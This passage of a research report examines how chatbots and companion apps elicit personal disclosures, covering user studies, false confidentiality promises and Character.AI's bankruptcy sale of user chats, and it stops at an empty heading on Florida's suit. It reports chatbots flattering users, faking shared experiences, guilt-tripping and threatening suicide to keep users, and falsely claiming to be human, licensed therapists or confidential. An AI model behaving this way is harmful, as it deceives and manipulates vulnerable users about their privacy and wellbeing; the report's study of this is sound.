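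People who didn't use chatbots were more worried about them than users were. About three-quarters of non-users were at least moderately worried about a chatbot service having data on their physical health, compared with fewer than half of users. But only 10% of the non-users who gave a reason for not using chatbots mentioned a lack of trust, while 65% said they had no need or opportunity to use one. Familiarity may reduce worry, or people who worry less may find more uses for chatbots, but we can't tell which from a survey taken at one point in time.

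### Whether users notice dark patterns

The Center for Democracy and Technology's taxonomy lists behaviour that researchers consider manipulative, but users may see the same behaviour differently. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios. Every scenario had two possible replies to the same request, only one of which contained a dark pattern. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which reply the participant preferred and who was responsible.

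People recognized some patterns far more often than others. Thirty-one of the 34 objected to a chatbot that turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual, and the same number objected to one that slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed an answer padded to prolong the conversation. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at recognizing these patterns.

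The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often participants recognised the dark patterns overall, 83% (310 of 374 cases) and 68% (an average of about 7.5 out of 11). The interviewers explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after hearing the explanation, though the paper doesn't say so. Both figures probably overstate how often people would recognise the patterns in everyday use, where a chatbot doesn't show a clean version of its reply next to the manipulative one and nobody asks users after each message whether they feel manipulated.

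When the chatbot in one scenario asked an unprompted personal question, one participant felt that it was snooping. Another said that the question crossed a line but did not call it manipulative, and thought that a more probing conversation could be fun with a chatbot used for entertainment. This supports judging such questions by why the person is using the chatbot. It also means that a company can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that its users are comfortable.

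People sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they recognised the pattern, as they did in 57 of the 310 cases (18%). Some enjoyed the flattery, and one wanted an inflated guess at their IQ because it was at least a definite number. Most of the others said they would distrust the chatbot, check its claims or tell it to stop, but some thought their only defence was to stop using it.

Participants variously blamed the company, the model and the user, whereas users of websites generally blame the company. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". People who regard a prying question as something the model simply does may be less likely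 to complain to the company that could change it.

### When the companion is a partner

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and not their own.

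Constant follow-up questions were the pattern closest to elicitation. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down. It encouraged him to describe his feelings, and he did, and said its words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling now. Another participant said her companion asked a new question every time she said anything. Chen and Hiniker point out that people in loving relationships don't end everything they say with a question.

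Simulated reciprocity also appeared outside the laboratory. When one participant talked about how his family didn't understand his autism, his companion claimed that it was autistic too and had been disliked for it at home. He felt they could relate to each other, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health.

Other companions pressured users to look after them. One man, who treated ChatGPT as his girlfriend, complained to it that he was tired of studying. Its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion picked fights and then blocked her, and she used up her free messages winning it back and had to pay for more. One character threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, a more extreme version of the pleas in the farewell experiments.

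Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but the excerpts show only how the chatbots behaved, not what the companies intended. Five of the 16 participants had relationships with general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek). A user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Participants chose which excerpts to share when asked about key moments in the relationship, so dramatic episodes are probably over-represented.

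The follow-up questions are harder to dismiss, because they are routine and ChatGPT made more suggestions in the logs over the same years. If the questions come from general training, a rule only for products sold as companions would miss much of the behaviour.

### The case for confiding

Users have sensible reasons to confide in chatbots, since a chatbot can't repeat what they say to their friends. For someone hiding an illness from her employer, a database in another country may well be less dangerous than a relative who might tell others. The people Chiu and Foote interviewed also said that being open got them better conversations and more support. Northeastern Global News' *“It’s a Fair Game”, or Is It?* describes an earlier study of real ChatGPT conversations and 19 interviews, which found that users constantly weigh privacy against usefulness and convenience.

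A companion can relieve a user's loneliness even when the user knows it is making things up. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, travelling alone, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She found the restaurant and said she no longer felt lonely, though she knew the business trip was fiction. Chen and Hiniker also cite research in which companions reduced loneliness, and a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people.

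Chiu and Foote do not consider people irrational for worrying about privacy and confiding anyway. One interviewee had studied the provider's privacy rules before opening up and was comfortable with them. Another accepted that companies would use conversations to improve their models, but still worried about security breaches. These are informed trade-offs, and describing them as manipulation would be condescending.

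The surveys suggest that such users are a minority. A person knows from experience how much better she feels after a conversation, but if she believes that deleting it will make the model forget, she misunderstands what she is giving up. Some people have also given up on privacy because they assume that companies already have all their information, which is different from agreeing to share more. Most users might confide just as much if they understood the terms, but none of these studies explained the terms to people and then measured whether they disclosed less.

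### Where logs and self-reports clash

People say they are much more cautious with chatbots than their chat logs suggest. In the American survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 61% felt uncomfortable sharing personal data with chatbots and 70% were hesitant to share medical information. In the ChatGPT histories, health was the most common topic, and about half of the conversations about it contained personal data. The people Chiu and Foote interviewed often avoided giving their location, yet locations were what ChatGPT users disclosed most often.

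Some of this gap comes from comparing different people and products. People who hesitate to share information may also still share it, and a town mentioned in a request for restaurant tips is less revealing than a home address. The wording of the questions probably matters too. "Medical information" sounds like a doctor's records. A woman who asks whether she can drink wine with her antidepressant has disclosed a prescription, but she may only remember asking a question.

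Reports of past behaviour match the logs more closely. Among the people Zufferey and colleagues surveyed who used only online services, 61% said they had told one about their physical health at least once. So what people share seems to conflict more with how they feel about sharing than with what they admit to. A better test would compare reports and logs from the same people. Karnam and colleagues did survey the participants who donated their histories, and 45% listed medical advice among their main uses of ChatGPT, but the questions covered habits and purposes rather than what people thought they had disclosed. Researchers could ask donors that question before reading the logs, then check how much they had forgotten or never noticed.

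## What companion apps promise about privacy, and where the conversations go

A user who wants to know whether a conversation is private can read the company's privacy policy or ask the chatbot. Few people read the policies. When consumer groups asked chatbots, mostly characters that pose as therapists, they got promises of privacy that the companies' own terms contradict.

### What the "therapist" characters promised

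*In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* is a complaint about Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, two services on which users create characters for other people to talk to. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nonprofit consumer groups, sent it to American regulators in June 2025 with the support of 21 other organisations.

Its staff had tested the most popular therapy character on each service. Character.AI's "Therapist", which had more than 46 million interactions, told them that anything they shared was confidential unless a legal process required otherwise. Meta's "Therapyy" said it never shared conversations with anyone and was "HIPAA compliant". HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, covers healthcare providers and insurers, and the character was neither.

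Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI in *No license required*, a report for the federation and the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. The tester played a patient who was unhappy with an antidepressant and asked each character, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five said they would not, or not without permission. One added, "That's a promise." The psychiatrist made an exception for a risk of harm, as a real psychiatrist would. Details like this probably make the promises more convincing, because they copy the rules of a profession that does keep secrets.

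In both tests, the researchers raised the subject of privacy themselves. A false answer to a direct question can still remove a user's last hesitation, but it is weaker evidence of elicitation than an unprompted promise. The federation's complaint also quotes an unprompted promise. When a journalist from the news site 404 Media asked a character on Meta AI Studio whether it was a licensed therapist, it claimed that it was, added that everything they discussed was "completely confidential", and asked how that made the journalist feel about sharing what was on their mind.

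The testers tried only a handful of characters, chosen because they posed as therapists, so the results can't show how often companions in general make such promises. Neither these tests nor Zhan and colleagues' experiment could establish whether the promises lead people to disclose more. An experiment that changed only the promise would be cheap to run and would provide the missing evidence.

Neither company wrote these promises directly. A character's creator supplies little more than a name, a tagline, a description and a greeting, and the company's language model writes the replies. To see how much control a creator has, the federation's staff made a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. It still told them it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number that matched nobody in the state's register of social workers.

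That test concerned licences, but the explanation is probably the same for privacy. A model that has learned how therapists talk will produce the promises therapists make, whatever the creator wrote and even if nobody at the company decided to lie. This is only limited evidence against intent, because the complaint alerted both companies to the problem in June 2025. The federation also tested ChatGPT and got no claims of a licence or confidentiality, so companies can evidently prevent this behaviour, or at least make it rarer.

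### Characters that say they are human

In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking seven characters across five apps in November 2026 whether they were human. Two characters on Character.AI and one each on Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid said yes or something close to it. Pi and a second Nastia character said no, although the Nastia character claimed to "feel very much alive".

Some of these answers deceived nobody, because the characters were obviously make-believe. One on Character.AI was Oscar Wilde, who said he was "quite human" and wanted better champagne, and the Kindroid character was a time traveller. But the Nastia character that called itself "fully flesh and blood" spoke like an ordinary person in a chat window, and a lonely or confused user might have believed it. Phillips, a law lecturer who plans a longer study of companion apps' contracts, gives these exchanges as illustrations,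 not as a survey.

Four of the seven characters, including Pi, which had told the truth, also asked why the user wanted to know. That is a natural question, but it shifts the conversation from the chatbot to the user. The main lesson for privacy is that if a character's answer about whether it is human depends on the role it is playing, users cannot rely on its answer about where the conversation goes.

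Character.AI's best defence is a line that Hengesbach and Winters found below the text box, which told users to treat everything the character said as fiction. Therapist characters also carried a notice that they were not real people or licensed professionals, but it disappeared once the conversation started, and one character's own page described it as a licensed therapist. The permanent warning is enough for a character playing Oscar Wilde, but not for one that promises privacy, because a user who heeded it would disregard the promise and still not know who could read what she had written.

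### What the terms allowed and what the companies did

A promise can be false because the company's terms permit something different, or because the company has done something different. The table lists these separately for three services. It draws on the federation's complaint and on Hengesbach and Winters, and leaves out Character.AI's bankruptcy.

| Service | What the chatbot told testers | What the company's terms allowed | What the company did |
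|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | It would not share the conversation without permission | Training, new products, marketing and sharing with third parties | Trained its models on conversations |
| Meta AI Studio | Conversations were confidential and protected by law | Advertising, product development and sharing with third parties | Began using chats to target advertisements in December 2025 |
| ChatGPT | It claimed no confidentiality | Training, unless the user opted out | Let search engines list chats that users had shared, then withdrew the feature |

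Any service that stores and displays what people write needs some kind of licence to it, and lawyers tend to ask for more rights than the company needs, so broad terms are weak evidence of what a company does. Character.AI's licence was perpetual and irrevocable, and let the company "commercialize" whatever users submitted. The federation rightly read this as permission to do almost anything, but the licence doesn't show that the company had sold any conversations.

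Meta's case shows why the terms matter anyway. When "Therapyy" promised confidentiality in 2025, Meta had not yet started using chats with its AI for advertising, but its terms were already broad enough to allow it. Someone who asks whether a secret is safe also wants to know whether it will stay safe, and only the terms, or a law, can limit what the company does later.

Policies in the wider industry are no stricter. Hengesbach and Winters cite a Stanford study which found that six leading American AI companies train their models on what users type, and that only some of them let users opt out. Character.AI did not appear to offer an opt-out. In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and gave all of them its privacy warning label. It counted more than 24,000 trackers in a minute's use of one app. Trackers are pieces of code that report on a user's device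 or behaviour, often to other companies. The count almost certainly includes the same trackers firing repeatedly, so it is a better measure of how often the app reported on its users than of how many companies received the data. The market has also changed a good deal since the review.

### Training, advertising and accidental exposure

Companies admit most freely to using conversations for training. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a disclosure in which Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Jones adds that people can sometimes recover personal details that a model retains from its training. A user's confession could therefore surface in someone else's chat, though any particular one may never do so.

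Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to want intimate conversations. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used the contents of chats with its AI to choose which ads people see. Hengesbach and Winters argue that this rewards Meta for keeping people talking, but offer no evidence that Meta has changed how its chatbots talk to collect more information.

Meta also doesn't need to show anyone a transcript to target advertisements. A company can match advertisements to users itself, so the advertiser never learns what a user said. A chatbot's assurance that it "never shares" a conversation could therefore be narrowly true even if a woman who had told it about her antidepressant started to see advertisements for sleeping aids. Most people in her position would feel that someone had passed on what they said.

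OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start showing ads to people who use ChatGPT for free. Hengesbach and Winters warned at the time that nothing prevented it from following Meta and letting advertisers target people based on their conversations, though they did not say it had done so.

Companies also use the information they hold to bring people back. After the federation's staff stopped using Character.AI, they received emails promoting ten different therapist characters, the last arriving 18 days later. Hengesbach and Winters received similar emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". The preview showed the beginning of a message, but the email contained only a button that led back to the chat. These emails resemble the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. A language model might produce such pleas without anyone designing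 it to, but someone at the company had to set up the emails.

Conversations can also become public without anyone selling or stealing them. In 2025 OpenAI let people make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, and some then appeared in Google's search results. Users had to opt in, but critics thought the warnings were inadequate, and OpenAI removed the feature because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. As with Meta AI's "share" button, people exposed their conversations by making a choice they didn't understand. For someone whose conversation turned up in a search, the effect was much like that of a broken promise, though OpenAI had made none.

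### Character.AI's conversations go on sale

The fullest test of a promise of confidentiality came when Character.AI ran out of money. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US state of Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts under a court's supervision and sell what it owns to pay them. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that the company reproduced on its blog, it wanted to sell or license all or most of its assets. Disney had already made an opening bid, but it covered only a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims, which left the app, the brand and the conversations available to other buyers.

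Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the usual figure of more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts to company records that Kentucky quoted in its lawsuit, the first by a state over an AI chatbot. The records showed 21.6 million accounts created, but some people will have opened several and others will have left years ago. The number of active users is also uncertain. The states cited more than 20 million a month, a figure the company used to give, while a later government filing put it at 12 million worldwide. That filing also reported that customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform, which may matter more than the number of users, since it adds up to over 700 hours of conversation a year for one person.

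### The states' conditions and the Trustee's quotation

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any buyer of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes four of them:

- The buyer would need effective age checks.
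- It would have to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- It could not train models on chats beyond what users had consented to.
- An opt-out from advertising would have to cover a user's whole account, and not just one device.

The second condition addresses the source of the false promises, and the third and fourth address what happens after a user believes one.

The next challenge came from the U.S. Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the Trustee's filing of 27 October contrasted the company's plans with the chatbot's own statements. The Trustee told the court that when users ask whether their conversations are private, the chatbot replies that it is a "safe, confidential space" and will share nothing without their permission.

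The words are identical to those of "Therapist 1" in Hengesbach and Winters's test. The states also relied on that test, and Jones recounts that their notice quoted the character that had said "That's a promise." The consumer groups' report and the two government filings therefore all trace back to one set of conversations with five characters, which is too few to support the Trustee's general description of what the chatbot tells users. But the federation's 2025 test is separate evidence of the same behaviour, and nobody appears to have claimed that the quotations were wrong.

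A chatbot's small talk does not usually matter in a dispute over who owns a database, but here it did. Without proving that the promise was a binding contract, the Trustee could succeed by showing that users could reasonably have expected privacy and that someone independent should therefore review the sale.

### Does the policy permit the transfer?

According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company answered that its privacy policy already permitted it to transfer the data. Smalley reports that the policy allowed the company to pass on personal information if somebody bought the business, so on the text alone it had a good case. Such clauses are common, and without one, a company might have to shut down every account when it changed hands.

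The Trustee nevertheless called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. American bankruptcy law gives special weight to the policy in force on the day a company files, which here was the new version. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 did so under an earlier one. The Trustee therefore wanted the company to show what its previous policies had told users about a sale, how it had announced the changes and whether it had given enough notice. The July update would make the company's argument much weaker if it added the permission to transfer data, but would hardly matter if that permission had been there for years. The Trustee's request left this question open and did not show that the company had done anything improper.

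Even if the clause were perfectly clear, users would be agreeing to it long before anyone thought of a sale. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this point to Smalley and said users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. She also warned that removing names offers little protection, because months of detailed conversation can identify a person anyway.

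One argument against requiring everyone to opt in is that many people never answer such requests, and a user who missed the email could lose a companion she had talked to for years. Several of the companion users Chiu and Foote interviewed were more afraid of losing their conversations than of the company having them. A fair rule might let people keep using their accounts and give them a simple way to exclude their conversations before the sale.

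### An ombudsman and a contract

The Trustee and the states both wanted a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect customers but can't block it. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one, and by mid-November he had ordered the appointment. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, describes the ombudsman's task as reviewing any proposed sale that involves accounts, chats or sensitive personal information. The Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, whose appointment reached the court's docket on 18 November, less than three weeks before the hearing on the sale.

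Meanwhile, the company had drafted a template sale contract, which it filed on 5 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the template included none of the states' nine conditions. A template is a seller's first offer, so the omission mainly shows that the company did not volunteer them.

On 16 November, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed an agreement to buy Character.AI's platform for $10 million, which served as the opening bid for the auction. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the agreement contained statements from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors. But these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments of its own for the period afterwards. The deal also depended on a court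 order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent, protect the buyer from claims over users' past conversations, and impose no obligations that the buyer had not accepted.

A buyer has ordinary reasons to want all this. Families had sued over suicides and other harm that they blamed on the chatbots, and nobody would pay much for a platform that came with those claims. But this meant that users could get lasting protection only from the judge's order or from general law, and the buyer could back out of the deal if the order was too strict.

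### The auction of December 2026

The auction raised the price well above the opening bid of $10 million. Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney would pay $20 million for its licence. Reports that the conversations were going for $10 million refer to the opening bid, which covered the whole platform, including its brand and AI models, so neither bid is a price for the conversations alone.

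The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that the chat histories had to be transferred so that people could still open them. This is plausible, because a companion without its memory is worth little to its users, and hence to a buyer. But the buyer could later abandon the plans it had in December. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in a letter that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the conversations. The buyer had announced no such plan, but the signed contract would not have ruled it out.

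Little was known about the buyer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, had set it up in November and owned all of it. Creating a new company for a single purchase is normal, but it left users with no record by which to judge whether to trust the new owner with their conversations. The assurance that the buyer was committed to high standards of privacy came from Character.AI, the seller.

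By then, opposition had also grown. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. According to Jones, they filed on 20 November and asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on that data.

By the time of the auction, the company had met part of this demand by announcing that it would not transfer under-18 accounts or their associated data to the buyer. The concession is substantial, since Rijo reports that users of 2.1 million American accounts had declared themselves to be under 18. But the states believe that many children gave a false age, which puts them in the records as adults. If the company sorts accounts by declared age, it will sell those children's conversations with the rest. The sale also includes the AI models, so if minors' conversations helped to train them, the buyer will still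 get whatever the models learned from those conversations.

Jones, who wanted the judge to halt the sale of the data and models, notes that the company told its buyer it kept records of the source of each model's training data and the consents that applied. Those records could show how far the second problem extends. Checking them would take time, and Jones accepts that a court has reason to sell assets before they lose value. Delay could also put privacy at risk, because a bankrupt company may struggle to keep a large store of intimate conversations secure.

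### The 23andMe precedent

The nearest precedent is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025 with data on 13 million customers. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, states asked that no one's genetic data be transferred without that person's express consent. The company replied that this was unnecessary and impractical. Several states then agreed not to oppose a sale to a buyer controlled by the founder if it included safeguards, among them a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. The court approved the sale, which closed in July 2025.

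A similar compromise would be possible for Character.AI, but harder, for two reasons. People already knew something about the founder of 23andMe, and a right to delete is simpler to honour for a genetic file than for conversations that have already been used to train a model.

As of 6 December 2026, the judge had approved neither Character.AI sale. He was due to hear arguments over both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month. No conversations would pass to Smirks and Pangs under the deal until then. But Character.AI, whose characters had told people their secrets would stay "just between you and me", had already agreed to hand those secrets over, and its policy may well have allowed it.

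## Enforcement cases and what each one established

None of the main enforcement cases over chatbots has ended in a ruling that a company broke the law by drawing out personal information. Regulators in South Korea and Italy have penalised companies for how they handled what people had confided. In the United States, several states have accused companies of something close to drawing out personal information, but no court has yet ruled on those claims.

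Findings, settlements and allegations carry different weight as evidence. A finding means an authority investigated and decided that a company broke the law, though a court may still overturn it. A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually without the company admitting wrongdoing. An allegation is one side's account, written to help that side win the case.

### What a regulator has to prove

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that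 injury.

Most states have similar laws, sometimes with looser tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on court decisions under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. It also argues that OpenAI fails the stricter three-part test, presumably in case the court applies that one instead.

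A false promise of confidentiality fits the deception test well. In 2014 the FTC settled a case against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily save them. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, so it could act against a chatbot's false promise without proving that such promises lead people to disclose more, which no experiment has yet shown. A sympathetic question is much harder to challenge because it makes no claim that could be false. The FTC would probably have to show that the question was unfair, which requires evidence of injury.

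The EU's GDPR puts more of the burden on the company. Before it processes personal data, a company needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent or a contract that requires the data. It must explain clearly what it does with the data, treat people fairly and collect no more than its purpose requires. It must also be able to show that it complies, so a regulator can penalise it without proving that anyone was misled or hurt. But the limit on collection may be weak for companions, because if an app's stated purpose is to be a confidant, the company can argue that almost any personal question serves that purpose.

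### Two cases about screens

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over its purchase buttons. The FTC alleged that players could buy an item with a single press, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Those allegations closely matched the unfairness test, because the FTC could count the injury in dollars, players couldn't avoid a purchase they were never asked to confirm, and the confusing buttons had no obvious benefit for them. Epic paid another $275 million over children's privacy, and the FTC also objected that voice and text chat with strangers was on by default for children and teenagers.

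The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. It sued under section 5 and a law on online subscriptions that requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken that requirement. Amazon settled the remaining claims for $2.5 billion a few days into the trial, so the court did not rule on the claims about manipulative design.

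In both cases the regulator could show a judge a fixed screen and count the people who had paid for something they didn't want. A chatbot's questions vary from user to user, and people who tell it too much usually have no financial loss that a regulator could count.

### The chatbot cases at a glance

| Case | What has happened | Status | Was elicitation at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iruda, South Korea | Fine of 103.3 million won in 2021 | Finding | No, the case concerned the reuse of messages |
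| Replika, Italy | Block in 2023 and a €5 million fine in 2025 | Finding, with an appeal pending when the regulator announced the fine | No, the case concerned legal basis, privacy policy and age checks |
| Snap's My AI, US | FTC referral to the Justice Department in January 2025 | Allegation, with the details unpublished | Unknown |
| Replika, US | Advocacy groups' complaint to the FTC in January 2025 | Allegation | Partly, through claims about emotional dependence |
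| Companion providers, US | FTC orders for information in September 2025 | Inquiry | Partly, through questions about engagement and the use of conversations |
| Character.AI, Kentucky | State lawsuit in January 2026 | Allegation | Indirectly, through claims about attachment and children's data |
| ChatGPT, Florida | State lawsuit in June 2026 | Allegation | Yes, as a small part of the case |
| ChatGPT, eight states | Separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026 | Allegation | Partly, through claims about dependence and minors' data |

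### Iruda and the meaning of consent

The Korean start-up Scatter Lab ran an app that gave dating advice to people who submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. It used these conversations to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users and made no effort to remove names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so someone chatting with Iruda could receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to somebody else. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the chatbot had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

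In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of the country's privacy law. The company said its users had consented, but the regulator decided that the mention of "New Service Development" in its terms was not explicit consent, because nobody could have known from those words that their private messages would be used to build a chatbot. Scatter Lab also broke the law by posting 1,431 messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with details that could identify people. The regulator's chairman said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case.

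The fine came to about 15 US cents for each user whose messages were used in training. The finding on consent matters more than the fine because the regulator held that a clause about developing new services, which many companies have, was too vague to cover training a companion on users' messages.

The apps had obtained the messages through a benefit-for-data exchange, giving users advice in return for intimate conversations. The findings concerned what Scatter Lab did with the messages afterwards. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to the reuse of a companion's chat logs, but not to the questions that produced them. Users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment from a Seoul court that is now under appeal.

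### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika in February 2023. It announced the €5 million fine on the app's American maker, Luka, in May 2025. In Garante privacy's *AI*, the announcement of the decision, the regulator set out what it had found:

- On 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
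- It had no way of checking users' ages, although it said that minors could not use the app.

The first of these is serious because Luka had invited people to treat Replika as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner without identifying a legal basis for processing anything they told it. The Garante also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were deficient. It ordered the company to comply with the GDPR and opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

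IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* says the decision upheld the ban, but the regulator's own announcement mentions only the fine, the order to comply and the new inquiry. It also notes that a pending appeal had suspended an extra penalty, which would have required the decision to be published.

Two of the GDPR articles in the case could in principle apply to elicitation. One, listed in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, prohibits collecting more data than necessary. The other, listed in the EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, requires companies to build data protection into a product's design. But none of the Garante's announced findings concerns what Replika asked people or how warmly it asked. The Garante probably cited these articles because the missing age checks let the company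 collect data from children it claimed to exclude.

The case established that a companion's maker must settle its legal basis for using personal data, its privacy policy and its age checks before it starts collecting what users confide. A company that did all three could still run a companion designed to draw out just as much personal information. The fine was also slow to arrive, coming 26 months after the block, and it punished the company for the state of its app on a single day in 2023.

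### The FTC's referral, complaint and orders

In January 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, to the Justice Department. The FTC said the complaint concerned risks and harms to young users but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered the questions My AI asked. The referral means that the commissioners who voted for it had reason to believe Snap was breaking the law or about to, not that the FTC had found a violation. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked evidence. One commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the complaint misapplied section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became the FTC's chairman four days later.

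Later that month three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker made misleading claims about the app's benefits and designed it to make users emotionally dependent, partly to sell upgrades. The complaint was closer to the subject of elicitation than anything in the Italian findings, since it concerned what the companion said and why. But anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, which does not have to act on it.

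In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affected children and teenagers. The companies included Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, but not Replika's maker. The FTC wanted to know how they made money from engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and how they used or shared personal information from conversations. Full answers could include evidence that outside researchers lack, such as internal tests of whether a warmer character makes people say more. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its earlier study of social media companies took almost four years to produce a report.

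The agency has since taken a step more like an investigation. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to an Axios report cited by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The emphasis on security suggests that the companies' recent hacking incidents prompted the demands at least as much as any concern about companionship did.

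### Kentucky and the attorneys general's letter

Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its founders in January 2026. The state alleges that the company designed its characters to simulate friendship, empathy and trust, and that this design creates emotional attachment. It also alleges that the company didn't tell parents its chatbots might assure children they were real. The state further claims that the company collected children's data without verifiable parental consent, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by two lawyers at a firm that defends companies, treats the complaint as a template other states can adapt.

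Kentucky therefore makes separate claims about attachment and data. To allege elicitation, it would have to argue that the company got the data through the attachment, and the summaries of its case don't include that argument. Character.AI's bankruptcy need not end the suit, because American law generally lets states keep enforcing consumer protection rules against a bankrupt company, but it would make any penalty harder to collect.

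A month before Kentucky sued, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character.AI, Replika, OpenAI and other AI companies. They described sycophantic and human-like outputs as "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy, and warned that these outputs might break state laws on unfair and deceptive practices. They asked for 16 changes, including safety tests, permanent on-screen warnings and keeping decisions about revenue separate from decisions about safety. None of the 16 specifically concerns how much a chatbot asks about its users or what the company does with the answers. The letter shows that law enforcers now use "dark pattern", a term from design research, but it has only the legal force of a warning.

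### Florida's suit against OpenAI

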